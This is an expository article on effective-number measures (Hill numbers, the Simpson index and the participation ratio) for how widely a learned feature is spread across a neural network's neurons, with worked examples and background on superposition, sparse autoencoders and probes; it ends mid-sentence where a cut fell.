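# Effective-number measures of how widely a learned feature is spread across neurons

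## Neurons, features and what can be spread out

An effective-number measure converts an uneven distribution into the number of equal parts that would be just as spread out. Ecologists use such measures to count the species in a habitat where a few species are common and most are rare. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use them to describe how many neurons carry a learned feature, such as the difference between a singular and a plural noun. A value of 1 means that one neuron carries the whole feature, and a value of 300 means that the feature is spread as widely as if 300 neurons carried equal shares of it.

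Calculating an effective number requires a measure of how strongly each neuron carries the feature. There are several ways to obtain this measure, and they can give quite different answers for the same feature in the same network.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. In a typical layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer of n neurons produces n activations for each input to the network, and these can be plotted as a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. This coordinate system is called the neuron basis.

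Only some of the vectors inside a network have axes that can usefully be called neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out, which they call a privileged basis. They start with word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If any invertible linear transformation is applied to the embeddings and undone in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before even though the axes have changed, so no single axis can have a special meaning. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom to change the axes.

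A figure for spread is hard to interpret without knowing which list of numbers it describes. Most language models are transformers, in which blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) compute activations with a nonlinear function and then mix them linearly into an output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the model Llama 3.1 8B for the units that control whether it continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. They needed about a hundred times fewer MLP activations than coordinates of the MLP output.

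A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: a curve in an image, say, or Arabic script in a text. The definition is loose, and the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* concedes that the literature has no good one. The usual working assumption is that features are directions. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, each feature f has a vector W_f, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activations are

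x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The i-th entry of the feature vector W_f is how far the activation of neuron i moves when the feature's strength rises by one unit. A good deal of evidence supports this linear picture, but there are exceptions. The same essay cites an experiment on the image network InceptionV1 in which scaling up the activations of one layer could change the network's label from "cougar" to "fire screen", which should not happen if meaning depended only on direction. If a network represents a property nonlinearly, neither a single feature vector nor a measure of its spread can describe that property fully.

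### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, a polysemantic neuron to several unrelated ones. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons seem to be common. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, according to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. (Some of the rest may have no describable pattern at all, which is a different failing from having several.)

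The leading explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, and the small overlaps between them seldom do harm if only a few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to compress many artificial features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features, two dimensions and most features active at once, the network kept only the two most important features. As the features became rarer, it began to store more of them in overlapping directions. A feature in these models could have its own dimension, share dimensions with others, or not be learned at all.

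A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, which is only one explanation for polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next word perfectly for A and guesses among three words for the other features, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the features are not in superposition.

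### Where a feature vector comes from

The most common source today is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, the dᵢ are fixed directions of length 1, and the fᵢ(x) are strengths that a part of the autoencoder called the encoder computes from x. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the sum of the strengths, so that few directions are active on any one input. The directions are the columns of the autoencoder's other half, the decoder, and each column serves as a candidate feature vector. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 directions. One direction corresponded to Arabic script. In its decoder column 27 neurons had entries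 of at least 0.1 in size, and the three largest entries were all negative. As the squared entries of a column of length 1 add up to 1, those 27 neurons account for at least 0.27 of the total, and several hundred others may share what remains.

A simpler method needs no second network, only labelled examples. One averages the activations over inputs that have the feature, averages them again over inputs that lack it, and subtracts:

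v = ā₊ − ā₋

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives this formula for its mean-difference direction. A weakness of the formula is that the vector also includes any other difference between inputs with the feature and inputs without it.

One can also use the same labelled examples to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts whether the feature is present from a weighted sum of the activations. The probe has one weight per neuron, but a large weight does not necessarily mean that the neuron carries the feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one channel records a signal plus a disturbance, s + d, and a second channel records only the disturbance, d. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the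 best weights are (1, −1), and the second channel gets a weight of the same size as the first even though it contains no signal.

Their second example shows a larger gap. The means of two classes differ by (3, 0), so only the first channel distinguishes them, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, with variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. The optimal classifier then has weights proportional to (1, 2). Measured by the mean difference, the feature is on one channel, but measured by the classifier's weights it is on two, with the larger weight on the channel that doesn't distinguish the classes. For linear models, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers the direction of the mean difference. Here this gives 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42 for the first channel and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for the second.

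The same thing happens in artificial networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, inserted known concepts into image datasets, among them a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, the probes were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, but the mean difference lay closer to the concept's true direction. That reference direction came from pairs of images with and without the concept, which probably favours a method based on differences, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect the result. If the activations of the neuron that carries the concept are a thousand times larger, the mean difference on that neuron grows a thousandfold and the probe's weight on it shrinks in proportion. The spread of a probe's weights also depends partly on the penalty the analyst chooses for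 training, since an L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and an L2 penalty tends to share weight among correlated neurons.

A sparse autoencoder has a similar pair of vectors for each feature. The encoder's weights determine when the feature counts as active, and the decoder column gives the direction it contributes, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains. The two would ideally coincide for perpendicular features, but *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The gap was wider for features with close neighbours, because the encoder must then tell similar features apart. The decoder column is the natural choice for identifying which neurons carry a feature, because it corresponds to W_f in the linear picture.

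One method may yield a vector for a concept when another yields none. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports such a case in a physics network with a 256-dimensional representation. A probe predicted the error in a particle's reconstructed direction with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance, but no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for that concept. One could measure the spread of the probe's weights, but it is unclear whether they describe one feature or a useful blend of many.

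All of these vectors come from activations, whereas ablation measures how much each neuron affects the network's output. The researcher replaces one neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the output changes, then repeats this for every neuron. For small changes, each effect is roughly the shift in the neuron's activation times the sensitivity of the output to that neuron, so the effects depend on the rest of the network downstream as well as on the feature vector. Suppose that a feature raises five neurons by 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and that the output's sensitivities to them are ½, 1, 1, 2 and 2. By this approximation, every ablation has an effect of 2, so the feature looks evenly spread across the five neurons even though it raises the first neuron's activation the most.

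Such a list also depends on the value that replaces a removed neuron's activation and on whether neurons are removed singly or together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared replacement by zero with replacement by the average for groups of neurons. The resulting losses of accuracy had correlations between 0.80 and 0.98, so the choice changes the numbers somewhat but does not overturn the results. Removing neurons singly or together matters because one neuron may make up for the loss of another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) therefore tests every possible subset of a group of nine neurons involved in the plural ending -s. Those neurons lie in seven different layers, so they describe a behaviour of the whole model and do not form a feature vector of any one layer.

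A good geometric match does not guarantee a matching effect either. For example, a decoder column can closely match its target direction even though the encoder almost never activates the feature. In an audit of autoencoder features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.657 between how closely a decoder column matched its target direction and how specifically ablating the feature affected that target.

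### Four quantities in one table

The feature vectors of a layer form a table with a row for each feature and a column for each neuron. Here is an invented layer with six neurons and three features.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

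Each row shows how a feature is spread across neurons. Feature A is spread across five neurons, and features B and C are on one each.

The spread of a neuron over features is a property of a column. Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it carries both A and C. Neurons 2 to 5 are monosemantic because they carry only A, even though A is widely spread. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, fill such a table with probe-based importances and compute an entropy in each direction. They call concentration of a feature on few neurons "completeness" and concentration of a neuron on few features "disentanglement", and they report the two scores separately. Neuroscientists have a parallel pair of terms. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* uses the same formula for "population sparseness", which describes how responses to one odour are distributed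 over cells, and "lifetime sparseness", which describes how one cell's responses are distributed over odours.

Columns are harder to interpret than rows because they depend on how each row is scaled. Doubling every entry in row A, which amounts to measuring A's strength in units twice as large, keeps the proportions within the row but makes neuron 1 look mainly like an A neuron. With every row scaled to length 1, as is usual for decoder columns, neuron 1 has entries of 0.78 for A and 1 for C. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) studies a neuron's mixture without such a table, by splitting the neuron's weights into components tied to different sets of words. Deleting a component from a neuron's output weights cut the expression of that component's words by 87 to 90 percent.

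The number of features in the layer is the number of rows, which under superposition exceeds the number of columns. Neither the row scores nor the column scores measure this number. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) proves a related point about the scores of Eastwood and colleagues. A factor that the network never encodes has zero importance everywhere, so it drops out of the weighted averages and does not lower the scores. A layer that has lost half of its features can still get perfect scores of both kinds.

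The last of the four quantities is the number of directions in which the layer's activity varies, which depends on the inputs as well as on the table. If B and C always occur together and in equal strength, the activity in the invented layer varies along only two directions, row A and the sum of rows B and C, although there are three features. This number can never exceed the number of neurons, however many rows the table has. The four quantities can vary independently, so one cannot be used in place of another.

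### Amplitude shares and energy shares

To measure the spread of a row, one first turns its entries into shares that add up to 1. For a feature vector with entries vᵢ there are two common ways to do so:

- amplitude shares: aᵢ = |vᵢ| / Σ|vⱼ|
- energy shares: eᵢ = vᵢ² / Σvⱼ²

The standard example is row A of the table, the vector (4, 2, 2, 1, 1) with zeros for all other neurons. The absolute values of its entries sum to 10, and their squares sum to 26.

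| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Amplitude share | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Energy share | 16/26 ≈ 0.615 | 4/26 ≈ 0.154 | 4/26 ≈ 0.154 | 1/26 ≈ 0.038 | 1/26 ≈ 0.038 |

Squaring gives large entries a greater share of the total. Neuron 1 has four times the amplitude share of neuron 5 but sixteen times its energy share, and its own share rises from less than half of the total to well over half. An effective number computed from such shares, such as a Hill number or the inverse of the Simpson index, is therefore usually lower for energy than for amplitude, and a published figure is hard to use without knowing which shares it is based on.

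In the linear picture, neuron i's activation moves by vᵢ when the feature's strength rises by one unit, and the amplitude share is that neuron's part of the total movement. If the strength varies from input to input with variance σ², and other features vary independently of it, the feature adds a variance of σ²vᵢ² to neuron i. The energy share is that neuron's part of the variance added across all neurons. Eastwood and colleagues use amplitude shares for linear probes, defining importance as a weight's absolute value divided by the sum of absolute weights. Energy shares are convenient for decoder columns, which already have length 1, so each share is the squared entry.

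Neither kind keeps the sign, so a neuron that the feature suppresses counts as much as one it excites by the same amount. The three negative entries at the head of the Arabic-script feature therefore count in full towards its spread.

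## Hill numbers and the Simpson index

Counting the neurons with a nonzero share of a feature vector can mislead as badly as counting species. Leinster (2020) gives the example of the great apes in *Entropy and Diversity*. There are eight species, but 99.99 percent of great apes are human, so for many purposes there is effectively one species. The same problem arises with a feature vector that has one large entry and several hundred tiny ones.

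To apply the ecologists' measures, we treat each neuron as a species and its share of the feature as the species' share of the individuals. Ecologists count whole animals, so a species is either present or absent, but the entries of a feature vector can be arbitrarily small, and few are exactly zero in a trained network. This difference matters a great deal for any measure that gives much weight to small shares.

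### The Simpson index

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, a one-page letter to the journal Nature, proposed squaring each group's share of a population and adding up the squares:

λ = Σ pᵢ²

Statisticians already had measures of this kind, including one that Udny Yule devised for the vocabulary of literary works. But they defined these measures as calculations on a sample, and Simpson wanted a property of the population. The Simpson index is 1 when a single group holds everything and 1/n when n groups have equal shares, so a larger value means more concentration.

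The index is also a probability. If one draws two individuals at random and independently, λ is the chance that they belong to the same group. For a feature vector, one can imagine cutting the total amplitude into many small units and drawing two of them. With the amplitude shares of the standard example (4, 2, 2, 1, 1), the chance that both units come from the same neuron is

0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26

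Leinster similarly interprets the inverse as the average number of pairs that must be drawn to get one whose members match. Here, that number is 1/0.26, or about 3.85.

Squaring the observed shares overstates concentration when the sample is small, so Simpson also gave a correction. The correction needs whole-number counts of individuals, so it does not apply directly to the entries of a feature vector.

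Many ecologists prefer 1 − λ, the chance that two individuals belong to different species, because it rises with diversity. They call it the Gini–Simpson index, which differs from the Gini coefficient. Economists call λ itself the Herfindahl index, as *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) points out, and use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

### One formula for every order

By 1971 ecologists had so many indices of diversity that Stuart Hurlbert doubted whether the term "species diversity" could still be useful. In 1973 Mark Hill showed that several of the common indices belong to one family.

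The quickest derivation is the one that Jost (2006) gives in *Entropy and diversity*. Most indices of diversity depend on the shares only through the sum Σ pᵢ^q for some fixed number q, called the order. The Simpson index, for instance, has q = 2. To turn such an index into an effective number, one looks for the number D of equal shares that would give the same sum. Each of these shares is 1/D, so their sum is D × (1/D)^q = D^(1−q). Setting this equal to the observed sum and solving for D gives the Hill number of order q:

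D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

λ, 1 − λ, 1/λ and the logarithm of λ all lead to the same effective number of order 2.

At order 0, every non-zero share contributes pᵢ⁰ = 1, so D₀ is the number of neurons with a non-zero entry. At order 2 the formula becomes 1/Σ pᵢ², the inverse of the Simpson index.

At order 1 the formula breaks down, since the shares add up to 1 and the exponent is 1/0. One can still find the limit by taking logarithms:

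ln D_q = ln(Σ pᵢ^q) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, the top and the bottom of this fraction both approach zero. By L'Hôpital's rule, the limit is then the ratio of their derivatives with respect to q. The derivative of the top is Σ pᵢ^q ln pᵢ / Σ pᵢ^q, which becomes Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ at q = 1, and the derivative of the bottom is −1. Hence

ln D₁ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The right-hand side is the Shannon entropy H, the standard measure in information theory of how uncertain a random draw is. The Hill number of order 1 is therefore exp(H).

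The Hill number of infinite order is 1/p_max, where p_max is the largest share. The sum of the q-th powers of the shares lies between p_max^q and n × p_max^q, where n is the number of shares. Raising either bound to the power 1/(1−q) gives a value that approaches 1/p_max as q grows.

For the standard example, the family gives these values:

| Order | Formula | Amplitude shares | Energy shares |
|---|---|---|---|
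| 0 | number of non-zero shares | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 4.35 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 3.85 | 2.33 |
| ∞ | 1/p_max | 2.50 | 1.63 |

The same feature vector thus has an effective number of neurons between 1.63 and 5, depending on the order and the kind of share. A paper has to state both, since either can change the result by more than one neuron even in this small example.

The measures have different names in different fields, which makes the literature harder to search. The order 1 measure is called perplexity in information theory. The order 2 measure is called the participation ratio in physics and the Laakso–Taagepera index in political science, where it gives the effective number of parties in a parliament. The logarithm of D_q is the Rényi entropy, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. *Hill numbers for organisms and observers in space* (2026) extends the formula to the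 places where organisms live, so that it gives an effective occupied area instead of an effective number of species.

### Why the value never rises with the order

The values in both columns of the table fall from top to bottom, as they always do unless all the non-zero shares are equal.

Every Hill number is one divided by an average share, as *The community ecology perspective of omics data* describes. To see this, one writes the formula as

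D_q = 1 / (Σ pᵢ × pᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(q−1))

The expression in the denominator raises each share to the power q − 1, averages the results using the shares as weights, and then takes the (q − 1)th root. The result is called a power mean. It is the harmonic mean at order 0, the geometric mean at order 1, the arithmetic mean at order 2 and the largest share at infinite order. For the amplitude shares in the example, these means are 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.40, and dividing 1 by each gives the column in the table.

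A power mean never falls when its exponent rises. Take two exponents s and t with 0 < s < t. Raising a number to the power t/s is a convex operation, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the raised numbers is at least as large as the average raised to that power. Applied to the numbers pᵢ^s, this gives

(Σ pᵢ × pᵢ^s)^(t/s) ≤ Σ pᵢ × pᵢ^t

and taking the t-th root of both sides shows that the mean with exponent t is at least as large as the mean with exponent s. A similar argument works for negative exponents. Since the average share can only rise with q, one divided by it can only fall.

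The size of the fall therefore measures how uneven the shares are. Jost describes a community with 100 species, a Shannon entropy of 3.91 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.967. These figures are hard to compare directly, but as effective numbers they are 100, 50 and 30. The steep drop indicates that a few species dominate. For a feature spread equally across 100 neurons, all three effective numbers would be 100.

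### Doubling the neurons should double the count

Suppose that a feature occupies five neurons with the entries 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and that another five neurons carry an identical copy of this pattern. Twice as many neurons now carry the feature, in the same proportions, so a measure of spread ought to double. Ecologists call this requirement the replication principle. Each Hill number satisfies it. Every share is half as large as before and there are two of each, so the sum becomes

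2 × Σ (pᵢ/2)^q = 2^(1−q) × Σ pᵢ^q

and raising this to the power 1/(1−q) gives exactly 2D_q. In the example, the amplitude-based values for orders 0, 1 and 2 rise to 10, 8.71 and 7.69.

The exact doubling requires the two copies to be equally strong and share no neurons. If the entries in the second copy are a quarter as large, the two copies hold 0.8 and 0.2 of the amplitude. The order-2 value then rises by a factor of 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 1.47, from 3.85 to 5.66. This calculation uses only the effective number within each copy and each copy's share of the total amplitude. Leinster proves that these quantities are enough for every order and any number of non-overlapping groups, so a researcher can compute a feature's spread over a very large layer from the effective numbers and shares of the layer's parts.

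The raw indices do not satisfy the replication principle, and they can make large differences look negligible. If a feature shrinks from 100 equally loaded neurons to 50, the Gini–Simpson index falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, and the Shannon entropy falls by 15 percent, from 4.61 to 3.91. In an example from Jost, an experimental treatment lowers the entropy of a community from 4.5 to 4.1. This is a fall from 90 to 60 effective species, but a researcher who saw only the entropies could easily dismiss it as a small effect.

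Ratios of raw indices are even less reliable. Some ecologists measured how similar two communities are by dividing their average diversity by the diversity of both together. This ratio is 1 if the communities are identical, and should be 0.5 if they have no species in common. Jost tries this on two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, with 50 equally common species each and none in common. The ratio is 0.5 for the number of species, but 0.85 for the Shannon entropy and 0.99 for the Gini–Simpson index, which suggests that the two communities are almost the same. Converting to effective numbers first gives 0.5 in every case. The same figures would result for two features spread evenly over 50 neurons each with no neuron in common, so a researcher who used the Gini–Simpson ratio to measure overlap would conclude that these features overlap almost completely.

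The effect also appears in data on butterflies from a South American rain forest, where the canopy and understory have largely different species. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer as in the other. The Gini–Simpson ratio for the two communities was 0.95, but the ratio of effective numbers was 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.5.

Some ecologists object to making Hill numbers the standard for every purpose. In *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, Ricotta and Feoli (2024) argue that a measure that grows in proportion to the number of species is often the wrong choice. Adding one species to a community of five may change how the community works far more than adding one to a community of five hundred. With S equally common species, each additional species raises the Shannon entropy by about 1/S and the Gini–Simpson index by about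 1/S², but always raises a Hill number by 1. In *Is there a "true" diversity?*, Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008) objected to Jost calling Hill numbers the "true" diversity.

The objection has some force for neural networks. When one neuron fails, a feature spread across five neurons suffers much more than one spread across five hundred, so an index that levels off may predict the damage better. That is a reason to transform the effective number when relating it to other quantities, but a measure reported as a number of neurons should still double when the neurons double. Converting between a raw index and its Hill number loses no information, because each determines the other exactly.

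### Which order to report

The order of the Hill number can change which of two features ranks as more widely spread. A feature that three neurons carry equally has a Hill number of 3 at every order. Computed from energy shares, the standard example's Hill number is higher than this at order 1 (3.08) but lower at order 2 (2.33). Computed from amplitude shares, it stays above 3 until well past order 5.

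Such reversals are common in practice. Leinster cites a table of Hill numbers for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. For at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the order. Neither ranking is wrong, since the choice of order depends on whether someone cares about every rare species (low orders) or about the few species that dominate (high orders).

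For feature vectors, order 0 is the easiest to rule out. If a sixth neuron in the example has an entry of 0.001, the order-0 value jumps from 5 to 6, while the amplitude-based order-2 value stays at 3.85. Leinster explains that the Hill number changes continuously with the shares for every order above zero, but at order 0 it jumps as soon as a share stops being exactly zero. Estimated feature vectors rarely contain exact zeros, so the order-0 value is often the width of the layer. Infinite order has the opposite defect of ignoring every share except the largest. The practical dispute is mostly between orders 1 and 2.

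Jost argues for order 1 because only it weighs each species exactly by its frequency. Orders below 1 give rare species more weight than their frequency warrants, and orders above 1 give common species more. This is a good reason to treat order 1 as the neutral choice when the shares are frequencies. It is less persuasive for feature vectors, because the shares can be computed from amplitude or energy, and the argument doesn't determine which is the right "frequency".

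In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious argument, that the choice of measure is mathematically determined. They use exp(H) to count the effective features in a layer. They say the following properties characterise the Shannon entropy uniquely up to a constant factor: it gives the shortest average code length, adds up over independent sets, changes continuously, is greatest when all shares are equal, and grows when one adds features.

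Most of these properties also hold for orders near 1. Leinster notes that one of Rényi's purposes in 1961 was to show that the Shannon entropy is far from the only useful quantity that adds up over independent sets. Rényi entropies of every order add up in this way, and those of every order above zero are also continuous and greatest when the shares are equal. The last property on the list holds for every order when the shares are equal, but in general it fails even for the Shannon entropy. For example, if a layer has 100 equally strong features and acquires one more that takes nine tenths of the total, exp(H) falls from 100 to about 2.2.

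The code length is a real distinction, but it concerns how long messages must be, and it is not obvious why the number of neurons that carry a feature should depend on that.

A better argument for order 1 is that it splits the spread cleanly into a part between groups and a part within them. Suppose that neuron 1 of the example forms one group, with 0.4 of the amplitude, and the other four neurons form another, with 0.6. At order 1, the effective number of groups is 1.96. The effective numbers of neurons within the two groups are 1 and 3.78, and their geometric mean, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, is 2.22. The product of 1.96 and 2.22 is 4.35, the value for the whole vector. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) reports a proof that order 1 is the only one that meets all the usual requirements and also allows independent between-group and within-group parts.

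A similar product exists at order 2, but the weights are no longer the groups' own shares. The effective number of groups is 1.92 and the average within them has to be 2.00. To give that average, neuron 1 must have a weight of 0.31, although it holds 0.4 of the amplitude. Jost adds that ecologists and physicists have proposed several definitions of the within-group part for the Gini–Simpson index, and that none has all the properties of the Shannon version. This is a good reason to use order 1 when measuring how much of a feature's spread lies between layers and how much lies within them. The argument does not apply to a single feature vector in a single layer, because there are no groups.

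Without a requirement about groups, the axioms lead to the whole family of Hill numbers. Leinster proves that these are the only measures based on shares alone that satisfy a short list of natural conditions, none of which involves q. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which develops measures of diversity for machine learning, relies on the same theorem. Hurlbert's preferred alternative, the expected number of different species in a random sample of a given size, is also a combination of Hill numbers. For two draws from the amplitude shares of the example, it is 2 − 0.26 = 1.74. For larger samples, the formula also includes orders 3, 4 and so on.

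Leinster therefore recommends plotting D_q against q, a curve that ecologists call a diversity profile. One reason is to keep researchers from choosing, knowingly or not, the measure that best supports the conclusion they want. Another is that the profile determines the shares completely, except for their order, whereas very different lists of shares can have the same D_q at any single q. A flat profile means equal shares, and a steep drop near q = 0 means many tiny shares.

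Plotting a curve for each of many thousands of features is hardly practical, but the values at orders 1, 2 and infinity capture much of the curve and take almost no computation. If all three orders identify the same features as widely spread, the conclusion does not depend on the choice of order. Otherwise, it depends on how much weight small entries deserve, and readers cannot see this in a paper that reports only one order.

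### Neurons that duplicate one another

All Hill numbers treat any two neurons as completely different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, describe the same problem in ecology, where a community of six barnacle species gets the same score as a community of six dramatically different species. In a neural network, two neurons may have nearly the same incoming weights and respond almost identically to every input. A feature that lies on both is arguably less spread out than one that lies on two unrelated neurons.

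Their solution adds a table of similarities. For each pair of species i and j, Zᵢⱼ is a number between 0, for species with nothing in common, and 1, for identical ones. One then replaces the share pᵢ, wherever it measures how common a species is, with

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

This is the average similarity between species i and an individual drawn at random, which Leinster and Cobbold call the ordinariness of the species. A rare species can be quite ordinary if it has many abundant relatives. The effective number becomes

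D_q = (Σ pᵢ × (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

with the sum over the species that are present. If all different species have a similarity of 0, then (Zp)ᵢ = pᵢ and the formula is the ordinary Hill number. At order 2 it simplifies to 1/Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ, one divided by the expected similarity of two random individuals.

Take two equally loaded neurons with a similarity of 0.5. Two random draws land on the same neuron half of the time, with similarity 1, and on different neurons half of the time, with similarity 0.5. The expected similarity is 0.75, and the effective number is 1/0.75 = 1.33. With a similarity of 0 it would be 2, and with a similarity of 1 it would be 1. (In this symmetrical case, every order gives the same value.)

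In the standard example, neurons 2 and 3 each hold 0.2 of the amplitude. If they are perfect duplicates, the order-2 value falls from 3.85 to 2.94. Replacing them with a single neuron with a share of 0.4 would give the same result, so splitting a neuron into two identical copies no longer changes the value. If the similarity between the two neurons is 0.5, the value is 3.33.

The similarities are difficult to choose. Leinster and Cobbold leave the choice to the user, who may use a genetic, functional or other notion of similarity. To convert a distance d between two species into a similarity, they suggest the formula e^(−ud), but the user must choose the constant u, which affects the result. For neurons, an obvious candidate is the absolute value of the correlation between two neurons' activations over a dataset. But a feature that makes many neurons rise and fall together also makes them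 correlated, so a strong feature on a hundred neurons would tend towards an effective number of 1 because it is strong. Comparing the neurons' incoming weights instead, or measuring the correlations only on inputs that lack the feature, could avoid some of this circularity.

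## The participation ratio of a feature vector

Physicists use the order-2 Hill number, which they call the participation ratio, to describe how many atoms take part in a vibration. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) traces it to Bell and Dean's *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (1970).

Any small vibration of a solid is a sum of normal modes, patterns of motion in which all the atoms oscillate at the same frequency. In a perfect crystal, the modes resemble plane waves that run through the whole material, but a glass lacks the crystal's regular structure. Bell and Dean calculated the modes of model glasses and found them generally less extended than those of a crystal. The modes were most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands. Oxygen atoms that did not bridge two silicon atoms produced a further band of very localised modes. A mode has one displacement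 per atom, much as a feature vector has one entry per neuron, so the same formula can measure the spread of both.

Physicists ask a similar question about electrons in disordered materials. P. W. Anderson suggested that enough disorder in a crystal, such as impurities in a semiconductor, would stop an electron's wave from spreading. This effect, called Anderson localisation, confines the wave to a few sites, whereas with less disorder the wave can extend over the whole material. The participation ratio distinguishes localised waves from extended ones.

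### The formula

For a feature vector with entries vᵢ, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σ vᵢ²)² / Σ vᵢ⁴

To see that this is a Hill number, write the energy shares as eᵢ = vᵢ²/S, where S is the sum of all the squared entries. The Simpson index of these shares is

Σ eᵢ² = Σ vᵢ⁴ / S²

and one divided by it is S²/Σ vᵢ⁴, which is the participation ratio. In the standard example (4, 2, 2, 1, 1), the squares add up to 26 and the fourth powers to 290, so the value is 676/290, or 2.33, as in the table of Hill numbers.

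Squares are natural in physics because a vibrating atom's energy is proportional to its squared amplitude, and the squared amplitude of an electron's wave at a site is the probability of finding the electron there. For a feature vector, measuring each neuron's share by its squared entry is reasonable, but it isn't the only option.

The fourth powers make the result depend heavily on the largest entries. In the example, neuron 1 supplies 256 of the total of 290. If a single neuron holds a share s of the energy, the sum of squared shares is at least s², so the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/s² however widely the rest is spread. If one neuron has an entry of 10 and a hundred others have entries of 1, the hundred hold half of the energy, but the participation ratio is only 3.96. With amplitude shares, the order-2 Hill number would be 60.5. A low participation ratio is therefore good evidence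 that a few neurons dominate a feature, but it does little to show that the others are irrelevant.

### One name for several quantities

Papers on glass usually divide the participation ratio by the number of atoms. In *Boson peak in covalent network glasses* (2025), for example, it is 1 for a mode with equal amplitude on all N particles and 1/N for a mode on a single particle. *Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021) uses the same convention and notes that multiplying by N gives the number of participating particles.

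The inverse participation ratio is normally one divided by the participation ratio, so it is large when few neurons participate. *A Basis-Dependent Kernel for Learning Quantum Phases of Matter* (Lindner, Mohr and Pérez-Salinas, 2026) defines a family of inverse participation ratios by raising the squared amplitudes to a power q before adding them. This is the sum Σ eᵢ^q in the formula for the Hill number of order q. The paper computes these ratios in several coordinate systems for the same quantum state, because a state can be concentrated in one and spread out in another. For a feature vector, the relevant coordinate system is the neuron basis.

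Not everyone follows this usage. *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) introduces an "inverse participation ratio (number)" that equals m for m entries of equal size, so it is the count and not its reciprocal. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, use "participation ratio" for yet another quantity, the sum of the absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of squares:

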